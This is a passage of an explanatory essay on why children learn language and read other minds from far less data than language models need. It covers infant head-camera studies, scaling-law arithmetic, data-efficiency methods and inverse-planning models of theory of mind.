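It is not decisive, because a small share of a child's day adds up. At 12 waking hours a day, the Tseltal children's three or four minutes an hour come to between 200 and 300 hours a year, and even the Tsimane rate of under a minute could mean tens of hours. Kuhl's infants needed less than five hours to learn to tell some Mandarin sounds apart. The little conversation these children get may also be unusually valuable. Laura Shneidman and Susan Goldin-Meadow (2012) studied children in a Yucatec Mayan village, where adults address small children much less than in the United States. The number of different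 words adults said to a child at age two predicted her vocabulary size a year later, while the words she overheard did not. Adriana Weisleder and Anne Fernald (2013) found much the same in Spanish-speaking families in the United States. Both studies are correlational, so perhaps children who learn quickly get adults to talk to them more.

Children can also get plenty of teaching with little conversation. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* describes video recordings of Aka infants in central Africa, whose families taught them in several ways. Some of the teachers were two or three years old. Teaching seems to become rare among the Aka after early childhood.

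These studies suggest that speech addressed to a child helps her vocabulary grow, but there is much less evidence that she needs large amounts of it to learn grammar.

### Giving a model a child's experience

Researchers can also test what contact and curiosity contribute by training a network on what a child sees and hears, without letting it respond. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that an Australian boy, Sam, wore on his head between the ages of six and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking time, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective*. The network learned to give similar internal codes to a video frame and the words someone said at that moment, and different codes to frames and words that did not go together.

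The network matched a word to the correct one of four frames from Sam's video 62% of the time, which is what a learner would score if it knew half the words and guessed the rest. With pictures from elsewhere it scored 35%, which corresponds to knowing about one word in eight. It did well with "car" and "crib" and badly with "toy", since toys don't look alike. Scientific American took the study to show that swift word learning does not require built-in assumptions. That conclusion is reasonable for a few common nouns, but the study did not test verbs or grammar.

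The network also benefited from choices Sam and his parents had made. Sam decided where to turn his head, and his parents often talked about what he was doing. This made his video much better data than 61 hours from a camera on a shelf would have been.

A larger study, *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It trained two kinds of network on 863 hours of head-camera video from many children, then tested how well they matched words and sentences with pictures. Guessing would score 50%, and the networks scored 53.6% and 50.5%. The same designs reached 66.5% and 61.9% after training on a similar amount of captioned photographs. A network that got about one item in 14 right and chose at random on the rest would also score 53.6%. Vong's network did not do much better than that with unfamiliar pictures, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

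Lin and colleagues think the networks failed because people seldom describe what a child is looking at. They measured how much better the real pairs of words and images matched than shuffled ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The captioned photographs scored above 0.9 and the infants' video below 0.1. In another experiment, one of the networks still scored 61% after they shuffled three-quarters of the photographs' captions, so it could learn despite a great deal of irrelevant language. Either speech around infants matches what they see even less often than those captions matched the photographs, or something else about the video, such as blurred images, also made learning hard.

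Training on the infants' images did not help these networks with language either. The language part of the better network scored 72.4% on tests of grammar and word meaning before this training and 71.4% afterwards. Children may learn more from each sentence because they can see what the speaker means, but these networks could not do the same.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the networks failed because they could not use gaze, pointing and shared attention, or connect words with things that happened a few seconds earlier or later. This is plausible, but they did not test it by adding these abilities. A nativist could equally say that the networks lacked an inborn idea of what an object is, or of what words are for. The failure does show that the raw video and speech, even though they reflect the children's own choices, are not enough for these two kinds of learner.

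### A thousand days of speech

The video in these studies covered only a small part of each child's life. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, usually for more than two and a half years. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network on the recordings of each of eight of these children, which contained 6 to 27 million words of speech per child.

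Each network started with no knowledge of English and received the speech in its original order, one day at a time. One part learned to divide the sound into 512 types of very short unit, and another learned to predict the next unit. After 12 to 15 months of a child's speech, the networks distinguished nearly all of the 39 English speech sounds. Their vocabularies also grew at about the same rate as the children's, reaching each stage within 22 days of the child on average.

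That match is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers adjusted three settings of each network to fit the corresponding child's vocabulary. They also counted a word as learned if the network could reliably predict its sounds, so the networks may not have learned what any word meant. The researchers also replaced the noisy recordings with clean computer-generated speech.

The study still gives some idea of how much experience such a learner needs. A network that received 30% of one child's daily speech learned only 80 of 649 common words by 24 months, while one that received 70% learned about nine-tenths as many as with the full amount. Besides hearing each day's speech, the networks needed to replay speech from earlier days, for a total of about 25 to 30 times each day's amount. Raviv and colleagues compare this to how the brain seems to replay memories during sleep, though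 nobody knows whether infants replay speech nearly as often.

The networks also learned speech sounds from audio alone, which Kuhl's infants failed to do with Mandarin. Audio can therefore contain enough information to learn a language's sounds without social contact, at least for a learner that processes thousands of hours of it with no lapses in attention.

### Conversation as training

Text-based models can at least train on something like conversation. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model on 10 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers, in groups of three consecutive turns. The model told a child's real reply from a random one 64% of the time, compared with 58% for a standard BabyLM model. But on BLiMP, a large grammar test, it scored 56% against the standard model's 72%. The standard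 model's more varied training text probably explains much of the gap.

The researchers then tried two kinds of feedback. Training the model to prefer real replies over random ones raised its score on replies to 68%. Rewarding it for answers that a larger model rated highly, or that resembled the larger model's own, did not improve its choice of replies. Neither method improved its grammar. Padovani and colleagues call the work a pilot study and did not search for the best settings.

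Other researchers have had similar results. Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi (2025) rewarded a model for sentences that were unlikely to make a parent ask what the child meant. The model then produced fewer ungrammatical sentences but hardly improved on tests of grammar. Ziqiao Ma and colleagues (2025) had a model try to continue a text, then showed it how a more advanced model would continue it, which helped it learn words. These results are what we would expect if interaction helps more with words than with grammar.

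These experiments leave out most of what Tomasello and Rowland have in mind. The models did not want anything from the people they talked to, could not see what anyone was looking at, and did not choose what to talk about. A transcript preserves the words of a conversation but little of what made them informative to the child. The results therefore show that training on dialogue text, with a simple reward added, does not make a model learn as efficiently as a child, but they leave open how much a learner would gain from taking part in a real conversation.

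## Why do large language models need so much more text than a child?

A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour encounters roughly 200 million by adulthood. Frontier language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), calls the difference close to a million-fold. Meta trained its open model Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, or 200,000 times the person's 200 million words. *Baby Scale* (2026) compares 10 to 100 million words in early childhood with 1 to 10 trillion for a model, a ratio of 10,000 to a million. Flapping Airplanes, a startup that raised $180 million to build AI that learns from less data, puts the human advantage at 100,000 to a million times, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*.

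These ratios compare amounts of text. They don't measure sample efficiency, because the learners end up at different levels. A frontier model knows chemistry, case law and dozens of languages, and much of its training text went into learning them. For grammar alone the gap is smaller. GPT-2, which got 95% of Yang and colleagues' island pairs right, learned from 40 gigabytes of text, or about 7 billion words. That is between a hundred and a thousand times what a five-year-old has heard. The same design does badly with a child's amount of text. The psychologist Michael Frank told *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-2 trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid" (Wilkins 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*).

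### Two readings of the gap

Patel concludes that humans are on "a different scaling curve altogether", and that making current models larger would therefore never let them learn from as little as people do. Shortly before, Samuel Knoche had argued nearly the opposite in an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026). He thinks most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, such as comparing an adult who has decades of experience with a network that starts with random weights. He attributes most of the rest to the brain's size and to a few methods that researchers already know in outline but have not yet built into language models.

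Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, replied under the essay. He believes the brain uses a much better learning algorithm than any researchers have found. He guesses that with that algorithm, one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch. Knoche expects such training to take at least a thousand times more computing than the best consumer card offers.

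Knoche and Byrnes disagree about driving, for example. A teenager learns to drive in 20 or 30 hours, while Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles. Knoche objects that the teenager has had nearly two decades of practice at seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. Byrnes accepts this, but points out that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on games, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he says, somebody would have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo did.

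Knoche answered that a large enough network might not fit in a car. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the brain has around 150 trillion synapses. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person. Byrnes is right that a gap remains after correcting for the teenager's experience, but that gap is weak evidence about what known algorithms could do at the scale of a brain, since nobody has tried them at that scale.

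### Can evolution count as pretraining?

The human genome is too small to contain anything like a trained network's weights. Patel makes this point in reply to the argument that evolution trained the brain over billions of years, so a fair comparison would include the data it used. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, which allows one byte for each of its roughly 3 billion base pairs. But a base pair has only four possible values, so it holds 2 bits. That makes the limit about 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's estimate for a frontier model, takes up terabytes.

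The human genome holds too little information to replace a large language model's training text. Knoche estimates that a token carries about 4 bits of information, so the genome's 6 billion bits are equal to at most 1.5 billion tokens. Llama 4 Scout's training text contains 40 trillion.

But a prior can contain much less information than the data it replaces. "Each bag contains only one colour" is a short sentence, but a learner who knows it can skip nearly all the draws from every new bag. If a child gains a hundredth of a bit about some rule from each sentence she hears, every bit that her genes supply saves her a hundred sentences. The file behind McCoy and Griffiths's practice languages was tiny, and an inborn grammar of the kind nativists propose would also take up little of the genome. Patel's argument therefore rules out inherited knowledge on the scale of a language model's, but not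 inherited biases.

Patel accepts something like this. He thinks evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the measures of error or reward that a learner tries to improve. Knoche also gives inborn rewards some weight, especially curiosity. He cites Agent57, a program that gets extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are so rare that many earlier programs failed. The two essays are therefore closer on evolution than they first appear, but they disagree about how much of the gap inherited biases and experience outside language can explain.

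### Do sight and hearing make up the difference?

A child takes in much more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data through the eyes as a large training set contains in text. Knoche thinks this is too high, because measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a fibre of the optic nerve carries about 10 bits a second, not the 10 bytes LeCun assumed, and because the two eyes see mostly the same things. By Knoche's figures, the eyes of a 12-year-old have still sent the brain about 300 terabytes, about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens.

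Patel estimates that a person receives, through all the senses, the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. At 4 bits per token, Knoche's figure is 600 trillion, over a thousand times more. Patel and Knoche are probably counting different things. Someone who sits in a room looking at a screen receives a steady stream of nerve signals, but almost all of it is predictable from the moment before. If each waking second contains 100 tokens of new information, the total by age 12 is 20 billion, which is within Patel's range.

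The essayist Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, thinks this redundancy makes totals of raw sensory data meaningless. He notes that small models learn images and sound easily, and that adding them to a language model's training has made little difference to how fast the model improves with more data. Lin and colleagues' networks likewise learned language no better with infants' video.

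People who are blind from birth test this more directly. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that over 99% of sensory data is visual. Yet blind people, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. Byrnes says anyone who plots children's sensory data against models' text should include blind and deafblind people on the same chart, and should also count the images that models train on.

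This is a strong objection to the claim that the quantity of sensory data explains human efficiency, but a weaker one to the claim that experience outside language matters. A blind child who handles a cup learns that it is solid, holds water and stays where she puts it, all from a small fraction of the bits that vision would have supplied. Knoche's explanation of how a child learns "zebra" requires only this kind of experience. By the time the child hears the word, she already divides the world into objects, animals and events, so she only has to attach the word to a category she nearly has. Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind learner, had also seen and heard for 19 months before she fell ill.

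Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language and still become fully intelligent. It is doubtful that all of them take in so little, because a deaf child whose parents sign may receive as much language as a hearing child.

### Why do new skills still cost so much?

Patel thinks trained models still need many examples to learn something new. If priors explain the gap between models and children, they should need few, since training has given them priors of their own. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write example solutions and marking schemes, even for tasks as ordinary as formatting a Word document. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. Patel writes that educated people, unlike AIs, "don't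 need 100 different professors to learn a new programming language."

Although large language models need far more text than a child, Knoche gives examples of them learning from very little. A frontier model can often learn a new notation from a single example, use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once, and follow the conventions of a codebase within a session.

Both descriptions are accurate, because they concern different ways of learning. Knoche's examples are of in-context learning, while Patel describes changes to the weights, which still take many examples. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) uses the transformer as an example. Models mastered this idea from millions of blog posts, tutorials, answered questions and programs that used it in different settings, not from the paper that introduced it. If an AI invented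 an equally important technique, a few papers about it would not teach the next model nearly as well. The essay predicts that sample efficiency will stay weak until AI systems help find better learning algorithms.

Spending on experts is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. Companies sell reliability, so raising a model from usually right to almost always right may be worth millions to them, even if it could do the task passably after a few examples. To support his argument, Patel would need to compare how well a person and a trained model perform after the same amount of new material, and he does not.

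Knoche thinks model-based reinforcement learning is the main thing missing for skills that need practice. Such a program learns to predict the results of its actions, then practises using those predictions. EfficientZero V2 (2024) learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play each. It beat the human score on 15 of them, but in *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 points, while a person scores about 70,000. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to find diamonds in *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the real game during training.

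Byrnes doubts that this belongs in a comparison with people. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and similar games, trained on 40 million games against itself. Byrnes says he would still care about the 40 million even if later work showed that it needed only 100 of them to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest. A person who plays chess in her head isn't paying attention to anything else, so imagined practice takes time away from real experience. This seems right for the waking day, but the brain also appears to replay experience during sleep, when there is little real experience to miss. And if real data are scarce and computing is cheap, as is true for many jobs that companies want AI to do, it doesn't matter that the practice was imaginary.

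### Would a bigger model need less text?

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any model. Patel compares its roughly 100 trillion synapses with 5 trillion parameters, though nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth. How much text the extra size could save follows from a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, named after their model Chinchilla:

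L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. A/N^a is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss due to limited training text.

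Training a model takes computing roughly in proportion to N × D. With the best split of a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger and the text 1% shorter leaves the loss unchanged. This is true only when

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

so the size term is b/a times as large as the text term. An infinitely large model would have no size term. It could therefore reach the same loss with a text term 1 + b/a times as large. Because the text term shrinks in proportion to D^b, the amount of text it needs falls by a factor of

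(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues published exponents of 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b, which give a factor of about 8.5. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in the fit, and their corrected exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37 give a factor of about 7. Patel did the same calculation and got roughly 10. With Hoffmann's exponents, a model 20 times larger, which would match Patel's figure for the brain, would reduce the text needed by a factor of only about 4.5.

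The calculation assumes that today's models split their computing between parameters and training text in the best way, and many don't. Companies often train a small model on far more text to make it cheap to run, in some cases using 2,000 tokens per parameter instead of about 20, as Kim, Kotha and colleagues note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). The size term is a larger share of such a model's loss, so by the same reasoning an infinite number of parameters would cut the text needed by a factor of about 140. This would change Patel's figure substantially but still leave most of a 200,000-fold gap.

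The law may also be wrong for a learner with very little text, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models that had plenty. Under the law, the penalty for limited text is the same for models of every size. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the penalty grew with size in models trained on 100 to 400 million tokens. Extra parameters therefore helped less when text was scarce, which is evidence against the idea that the brain is efficient simply because it is large.

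Kim and colleagues trained models of different sizes on 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to be Patel's estimate for a human childhood. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it memorized its text instead of learning patterns that applied elsewhere. They then increased weight decay, a constant pressure towards small weights, to about 30 times the usual strength, and every increase in size helped. By extrapolation, they estimated that an infinitely large model trained this way would do as well as the best model trained with ordinary settings on 2.29 times as much text.

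Strong weight decay raised the exponent for model size from Hoffmann's 0.34 to 1.02, so the scaling curve depends on the training method. Gwern goes much further, proposing that brains learn efficiently because they are enormously oversized and change their connections in very large steps. This would make them poor at memorizing and good at learning general patterns. He calls the proposal speculative and suggests testing it on models with trillions of parameters, which would be expensive.

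Byrnes grants that "brains are like insanely huge language models" is a consistent story, but he doesn't believe it. Brains keep learning throughout life and, in his view, don't learn by imitation the way language models do. He adds that the cortex's wiring looks nothing like the layers of a transformer. These differences are good reasons to expect a different algorithm, but we can't infer from them how much data it would save.

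### Do children speed up?

If people are on a different curve, it should be visible as they learn. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) looked for that curve in parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. The children were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese.

In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow as a power of her age. If every hour of listening taught her the same amount, the power would be 1, and doubling her age would double the odds. Estimates of the power ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At a power of 11, doubling her age multiplies the odds by about 2,000. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before she says it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

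Frank also trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a child hears by age three. The power for individual words stayed near 1. This fits the scaling law, in which every doubling of the text cuts the text term by the same share. With the published exponent, that share is about 18%, so each halving of the term takes 12 times as much text. A learner that improves at this rate soon needs trillions of tokens.

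The difference is large, but language experience may not be its only cause. Between one and three, children's memory and attention improve, they process speech faster and they pronounce words better, so the same word may teach an older child more even if she knows no more language. Frank also compares words that children say with words that models predict, and he accepts that he fitted curves and did not test a cause. Still, children do learn in ways that would speed up later word learning. Once they know that nouns tend to go with shapes, or can use the rest of a sentence to guess a new word, they need less exposure to learn each further word. Standard training seems to give small models little of this ability, although much larger ones learn quickly in context.

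### Getting more from the same text

AI companies have had little reason to use text sparingly, because for years it was cheaper to collect more. As they run short, researchers have begun to measure how much a model can learn from a fixed amount. The simplest method is to repeat the text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but the benefit of further repetition fell quickly. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that the returns from both repeating and paraphrasing level off.

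In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had another model rewrite each document up to 32 times. They also turned each original into one long document by inserting explanations of how each part leads to the next. The table shows how many times as much real text an ordinary method would need to match each improvement, though the baselines differ somewhat between studies.

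| Method | Real text (million tokens) | Equivalent to this many times the text |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding random words during training | 200–400 | 1.3 |
| Adding 32 rewritten versions of each document | 200 | 1.48 |
| Lengthening documents with explanations | 200 | 1.80 |
| One model of unlimited size, with strong weight decay | 200 | 2.29 |
| Averaging unlimited models of unlimited size | 200 | 5.17 |

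The last two figures are extrapolations. The best system the researchers actually trained averaged five models and reached a gain of 3.75. Averaging helps because each model picks up different patterns from the same text. Further work on large groups of models, trained for many passes over 100 million tokens, has raised the gain to about 13. The rewriting methods are less like a child's learning than their results suggest, because Llama 3.1, which did the rewriting, had been trained on 15 trillion tokens.

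Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining (2025) mostly avoids this problem. Zitong Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in a training set, trained a model to write one from the other, and added the model's output to the training text. Knoche reports that this achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much distinct text would have produced.

A prior can also come from data that contains no language. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to a hidden rule. To predict the next grid, the network has to infer the rule from earlier ones. After training on 160 million tokens of this data and then on ordinary text, the network had up to 6% lower perplexity (roughly, the number of likely candidates for the next token). Knoche treats this as evidence that useful priors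 for language don't have to come from real data.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated the experiment and found an improvement of 5.4%. The improvement vanished when they drew the network's starting values for each token from a much narrower range, because this helped the ordinary network more. With the same amount of computation, repeated passes over 100 million tokens of real text worked better than every kind of artificial data they tried. The networks gradually lost what they had learned from the grids once training moved on to language.

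One of their results partly supports Knoche. When the artificial training was added to the language training instead of replacing some of it, it still helped networks that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, about as much language as a child hears. With a billion tokens, the advantage was gone, as we would expect from a useful but modest prior.

None of these methods comes close to closing the 200,000-fold gap, or even the gap of a few hundredfold for grammar. Patel therefore seems right that networks trained with today's methods, even far larger ones, will not learn from as little text as people do. Knoche is right that the headline ratio overstates the difference, but the ingredients he considers missing remain mostly untested on language. The evidence doesn't show whether people need less text because they have a better learning algorithm, as Byrnes thinks, or because they have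 better priors and more informative experience.

Large language models' need for so much text does show that predicting the next token, starting from random weights, is a slow way to acquire knowledge. It doesn't show how quickly a model learns once it has that knowledge. A trained model's 40 trillion tokens are like the observations of other tribes in Kemp and colleagues' simulation. They may have given the model priors that let it learn a lot from a single page, or a mass of separate facts that help little with anything new, and we can't tell which from the size of the training set. Researchers could test this by choosing a technique introduced after the model's training ended, giving one copy of the model only the paper that introduced it and another copy the paper plus a thousand tutorials, and comparing what the two can do.

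## How do people read other minds from so few cues?

People guess at someone's motives after watching them for a few seconds, and they do the same with moving shapes. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked 34 of them to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The rest saw living things, mostly people, and over half told a connected story.

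Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people. All but one used words such as "bully", "mean" or "quarrelsome" for the large triangle, and half explained the triangles' fight as two men competing for a woman. When a third group saw the film backwards, nearly all still described human actions, but their stories varied much more.

Motives allow a short description of such a film. Heider and Simmel themselves wrote that the triangles "fight", because they thought a purely geometrical account would be too hard to follow. A learner that prefers short explanations would therefore have some reason to favour "the triangle is chasing the disc" over a list of positions. But cardboard triangles have no motives, and Heider and Simmel were not studying whether their viewers were right.

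### Thin slices

Later psychologists did study accuracy, using brief recordings of real people that they called thin slices. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) combined 38 results from studies in which people saw or heard someone for at most five minutes, then judged, for example, whether the person was lying or how good a therapist was. Their judgments correlated with the truth, or with experts' ratings, at 0.39 on average. This is roughly like being right 70% of the time on a question with two equally common answers. Judgments based on clips of under half a minute were about as accurate as those based on clips of four or five minutes.

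In the best-known study, *Half a Minute* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1993), nine students watched three silent ten-second clips of each of 13 university teachers and rated the teachers on 15 traits, such as warmth and confidence. The combined ratings correlated at 0.76 with the evaluations the teachers' own students gave at the end of the semester.

That figure overstates a single viewer's accuracy, because it is based on the average of nine people's ratings, which removes much of their individual error. The reported agreement between raters suggests that one viewer's ratings would have correlated at about 0.5. With only 13 teachers, the true correlation for the averaged ratings could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The teaching centre had also picked teachers with a wide range of evaluations, which tends to raise correlations.

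It is also doubtful that the viewers detected good teaching. *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching* (Uttl, Cnudde and White, 2019) reports that students' evaluations correlate at only 0.12 with how much they learn, and at about zero in studies that control for what students knew beforehand. *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* (Kornell and Hausman, 2016) reviews studies in which students of highly rated teachers did better on the final test but worse in later courses. The viewers probably predicted how much students would like a teacher. If students react to people much as the viewers do, the viewers only had to notice their own reactions to her.

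Other results have weakened too. Deception studies in the 1992 analysis had an average correlation of 0.31. But in 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the judgments of more than 24,000 people and found that they correctly distinguished lies from truths only 54% of the time. Murphy and Hall (2021), in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, point out that the 1992 analysis compared short clips in some studies with long clips in others, which is an imprecise test of whether length matters. They describe later work in which people could judge extraversion but not agreeableness from five seconds of video, and judged personality better from half an hour than from five or ten minutes. So people can learn something from a glimpse, but how much depends on what they are judging.

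### Simulation and theory

There are two classic accounts of how people read minds. According to one, the theory theory, people apply a theory of minds, which is a body of knowledge, much of it unspoken, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. Some supporters think children are born with the core of this knowledge, while others think they build it up from evidence.

According to simulation theory, we work out what other people think or feel by imagining ourselves in their situation and seeing how we react. To guess how a friend will take bad news, you imagine receiving it yourself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* explains that, on this account, we don't need to store general information about what makes people tick, because "we just do the ticking for them". David Hume and Adam Smith described sympathy in similar terms.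 The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed the modern version in 1986, and Alvin Goldman soon developed it further.

An experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1975 is hard for simulation theory to explain. Office workers who had chosen their own one-dollar lottery ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, while those who had not chosen theirs wanted $1.96. If people predicted the workers' behaviour by running their own minds on the same situation, they should expect this difference, but most people who hear about the experiment do not expect it to be so large. A simulation theorist can reply that reading about a ticket is not the same situation as holding one.

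Other experiments suggest that people simulate some minds but not others. Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein (2003) asked people at a gym whether lost hikers would suffer more from hunger or thirst. People who had just exercised, and were presumably thirsty themselves, were more likely to say thirst. Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth (2012) found a similar effect for cold among people who answered outdoors in winter, but only if the hiker shared their politics. Daniel Ames (2004) reported that people rely more on stereotypes to judge those who seem unlike them. A stereotype is a crude theory, so people probably use both theory and simulation, and simulate mainly when they think the other person is similar to them.

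### What resemblance saves

Simulating another person's mind takes little data because human minds share a design, or cognitive architecture. Someone who has burned her hand can tell how a stranger will react to touching a hot stove without having seen anyone else do it. Her own mind serves as the prior, so she needs evidence only about how the stranger differs from her.

Using her own mind as a model can greatly reduce how much a learner has to find out about a stranger. Suppose she wants to know how the stranger would react in 100 situations, each with two possible reactions. If she has no idea, she lacks 100 bits of information. If she knows that the stranger reacts as she would in 90% of such situations, she lacks only about 47 bits, and at 99% only about 8. The rest is already in her mind as a result of evolution and her upbringing, and she can retrieve it by asking herself what she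 would do.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, drawing on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, argued in a 2008 essay that this resemblance has an evolutionary explanation. Complex mental mechanisms depend on many genes working together. If a mechanism needed ten genes and only half the population had each one, about one person in a thousand would inherit all ten, so evolution could hardly have built it. Complex mechanisms should therefore be nearly universal in a sexually reproducing species. This is a good argument for a common basic design, but it allows people to differ in how strongly each mechanism works and in everything they have learned.

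### Working back from a path

Watching someone's actions can reveal some of these differences. Inverse planning means working back from what an agent does to the goals and beliefs that would make the action sensible. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that people do this with Bayes' rule, assuming that others act more or less rationally. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) used a story about food trucks to test a version that inferred beliefs and desires together.

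A hungry student leaves his office. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food, although the Mexican truck never appears.

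Suppose an observer first treats all six possible rankings of the trucks as equally likely, and thinks that the student makes the wrong choice one time in ten. The student walked past the Korean truck, then later chose it over the Lebanese one. If he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese least, both choices were right, and the probability of his path is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Under each of the other five rankings, one choice was a mistake, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. By Bayes' rule, this one short walk raises the probability that he ranks the trucks Mexican, Korean, Lebanese from 17% to 64%.

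This assumes that he thought his favourite truck might be around the corner. To infer how strongly he believed it, the observer has to consider what the walk cost him. Suppose that each step costs one point, and that lunch is worth 50 points at the Korean truck beside him and 80 at the Mexican one. The corner is 10 steps away, and if he doesn't find the Mexican truck there he has to walk 10 steps back. If he thinks the chance of finding it is p, walking on is worth

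p × (80 − 10) + (1 − p) × (50 − 20) = 30 + 40p

This is more than 50 only if p is above one half. If the corner were 15 steps away, p would have to be above two-thirds, so a longer detour suggests a stronger belief. But if Mexican food were worth 110 points to him, the original walk would make sense for any p above 29%. Because a stronger desire can make the same path worthwhile with a weaker belief, the observer has to infer both at once.

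*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) compared the full model with the average judgments of 16 people on 73 such scenarios. In a second experiment, people knew the agent's tastes and used his path to work out where three food carts stood. The paper also tested three simpler models. The table shows how closely each model's answers correlated with people's.

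| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from motion only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion-cue model uses associations such as "people want what they move towards". It did as well as the full model on beliefs, but the researchers had to fit ten numbers to people's answers, and then 48 new ones for the second experiment. The full model worked in both experiments with the same principles, which is better evidence that people reason in a similar way.

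These correlations measure how closely the model matched people's judgments, but they can't show whether those judgments were right, because the student was imaginary. The researchers also left out five scenarios in which no combination of beliefs and desires would make the path sensible. The 2011 study included such paths, and they accounted for most of the model's largest errors. We therefore learn little from the model about how people interpret someone who is confused or impulsive.

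Inverse planning is compatible with both classic accounts. An observer could work out which path would make sense by using her own ability to plan, as simulation theory suggests, or by applying a stored rule that agents avoid unnecessary effort.

### What infants expect

Infants seem to expect agents to act efficiently. In 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues showed 12-month-olds a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. They then removed the barrier. Infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it took a new, straight path, which suggests that the pointless jump surprised them. Baker and colleagues note that infants as young as five months can infer goals from actions, but that children don't reliably attribute false beliefs until around age four.

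Shari Liu and colleagues (2017) found signs of something close to inverse planning in ten-month-old infants. The infants watched a character jump a high wall to reach one target but refuse to jump an equally high wall to reach another. When both targets were then easy to reach, the infants looked longer if the character chose the second, as if they had inferred its preference from its effort.

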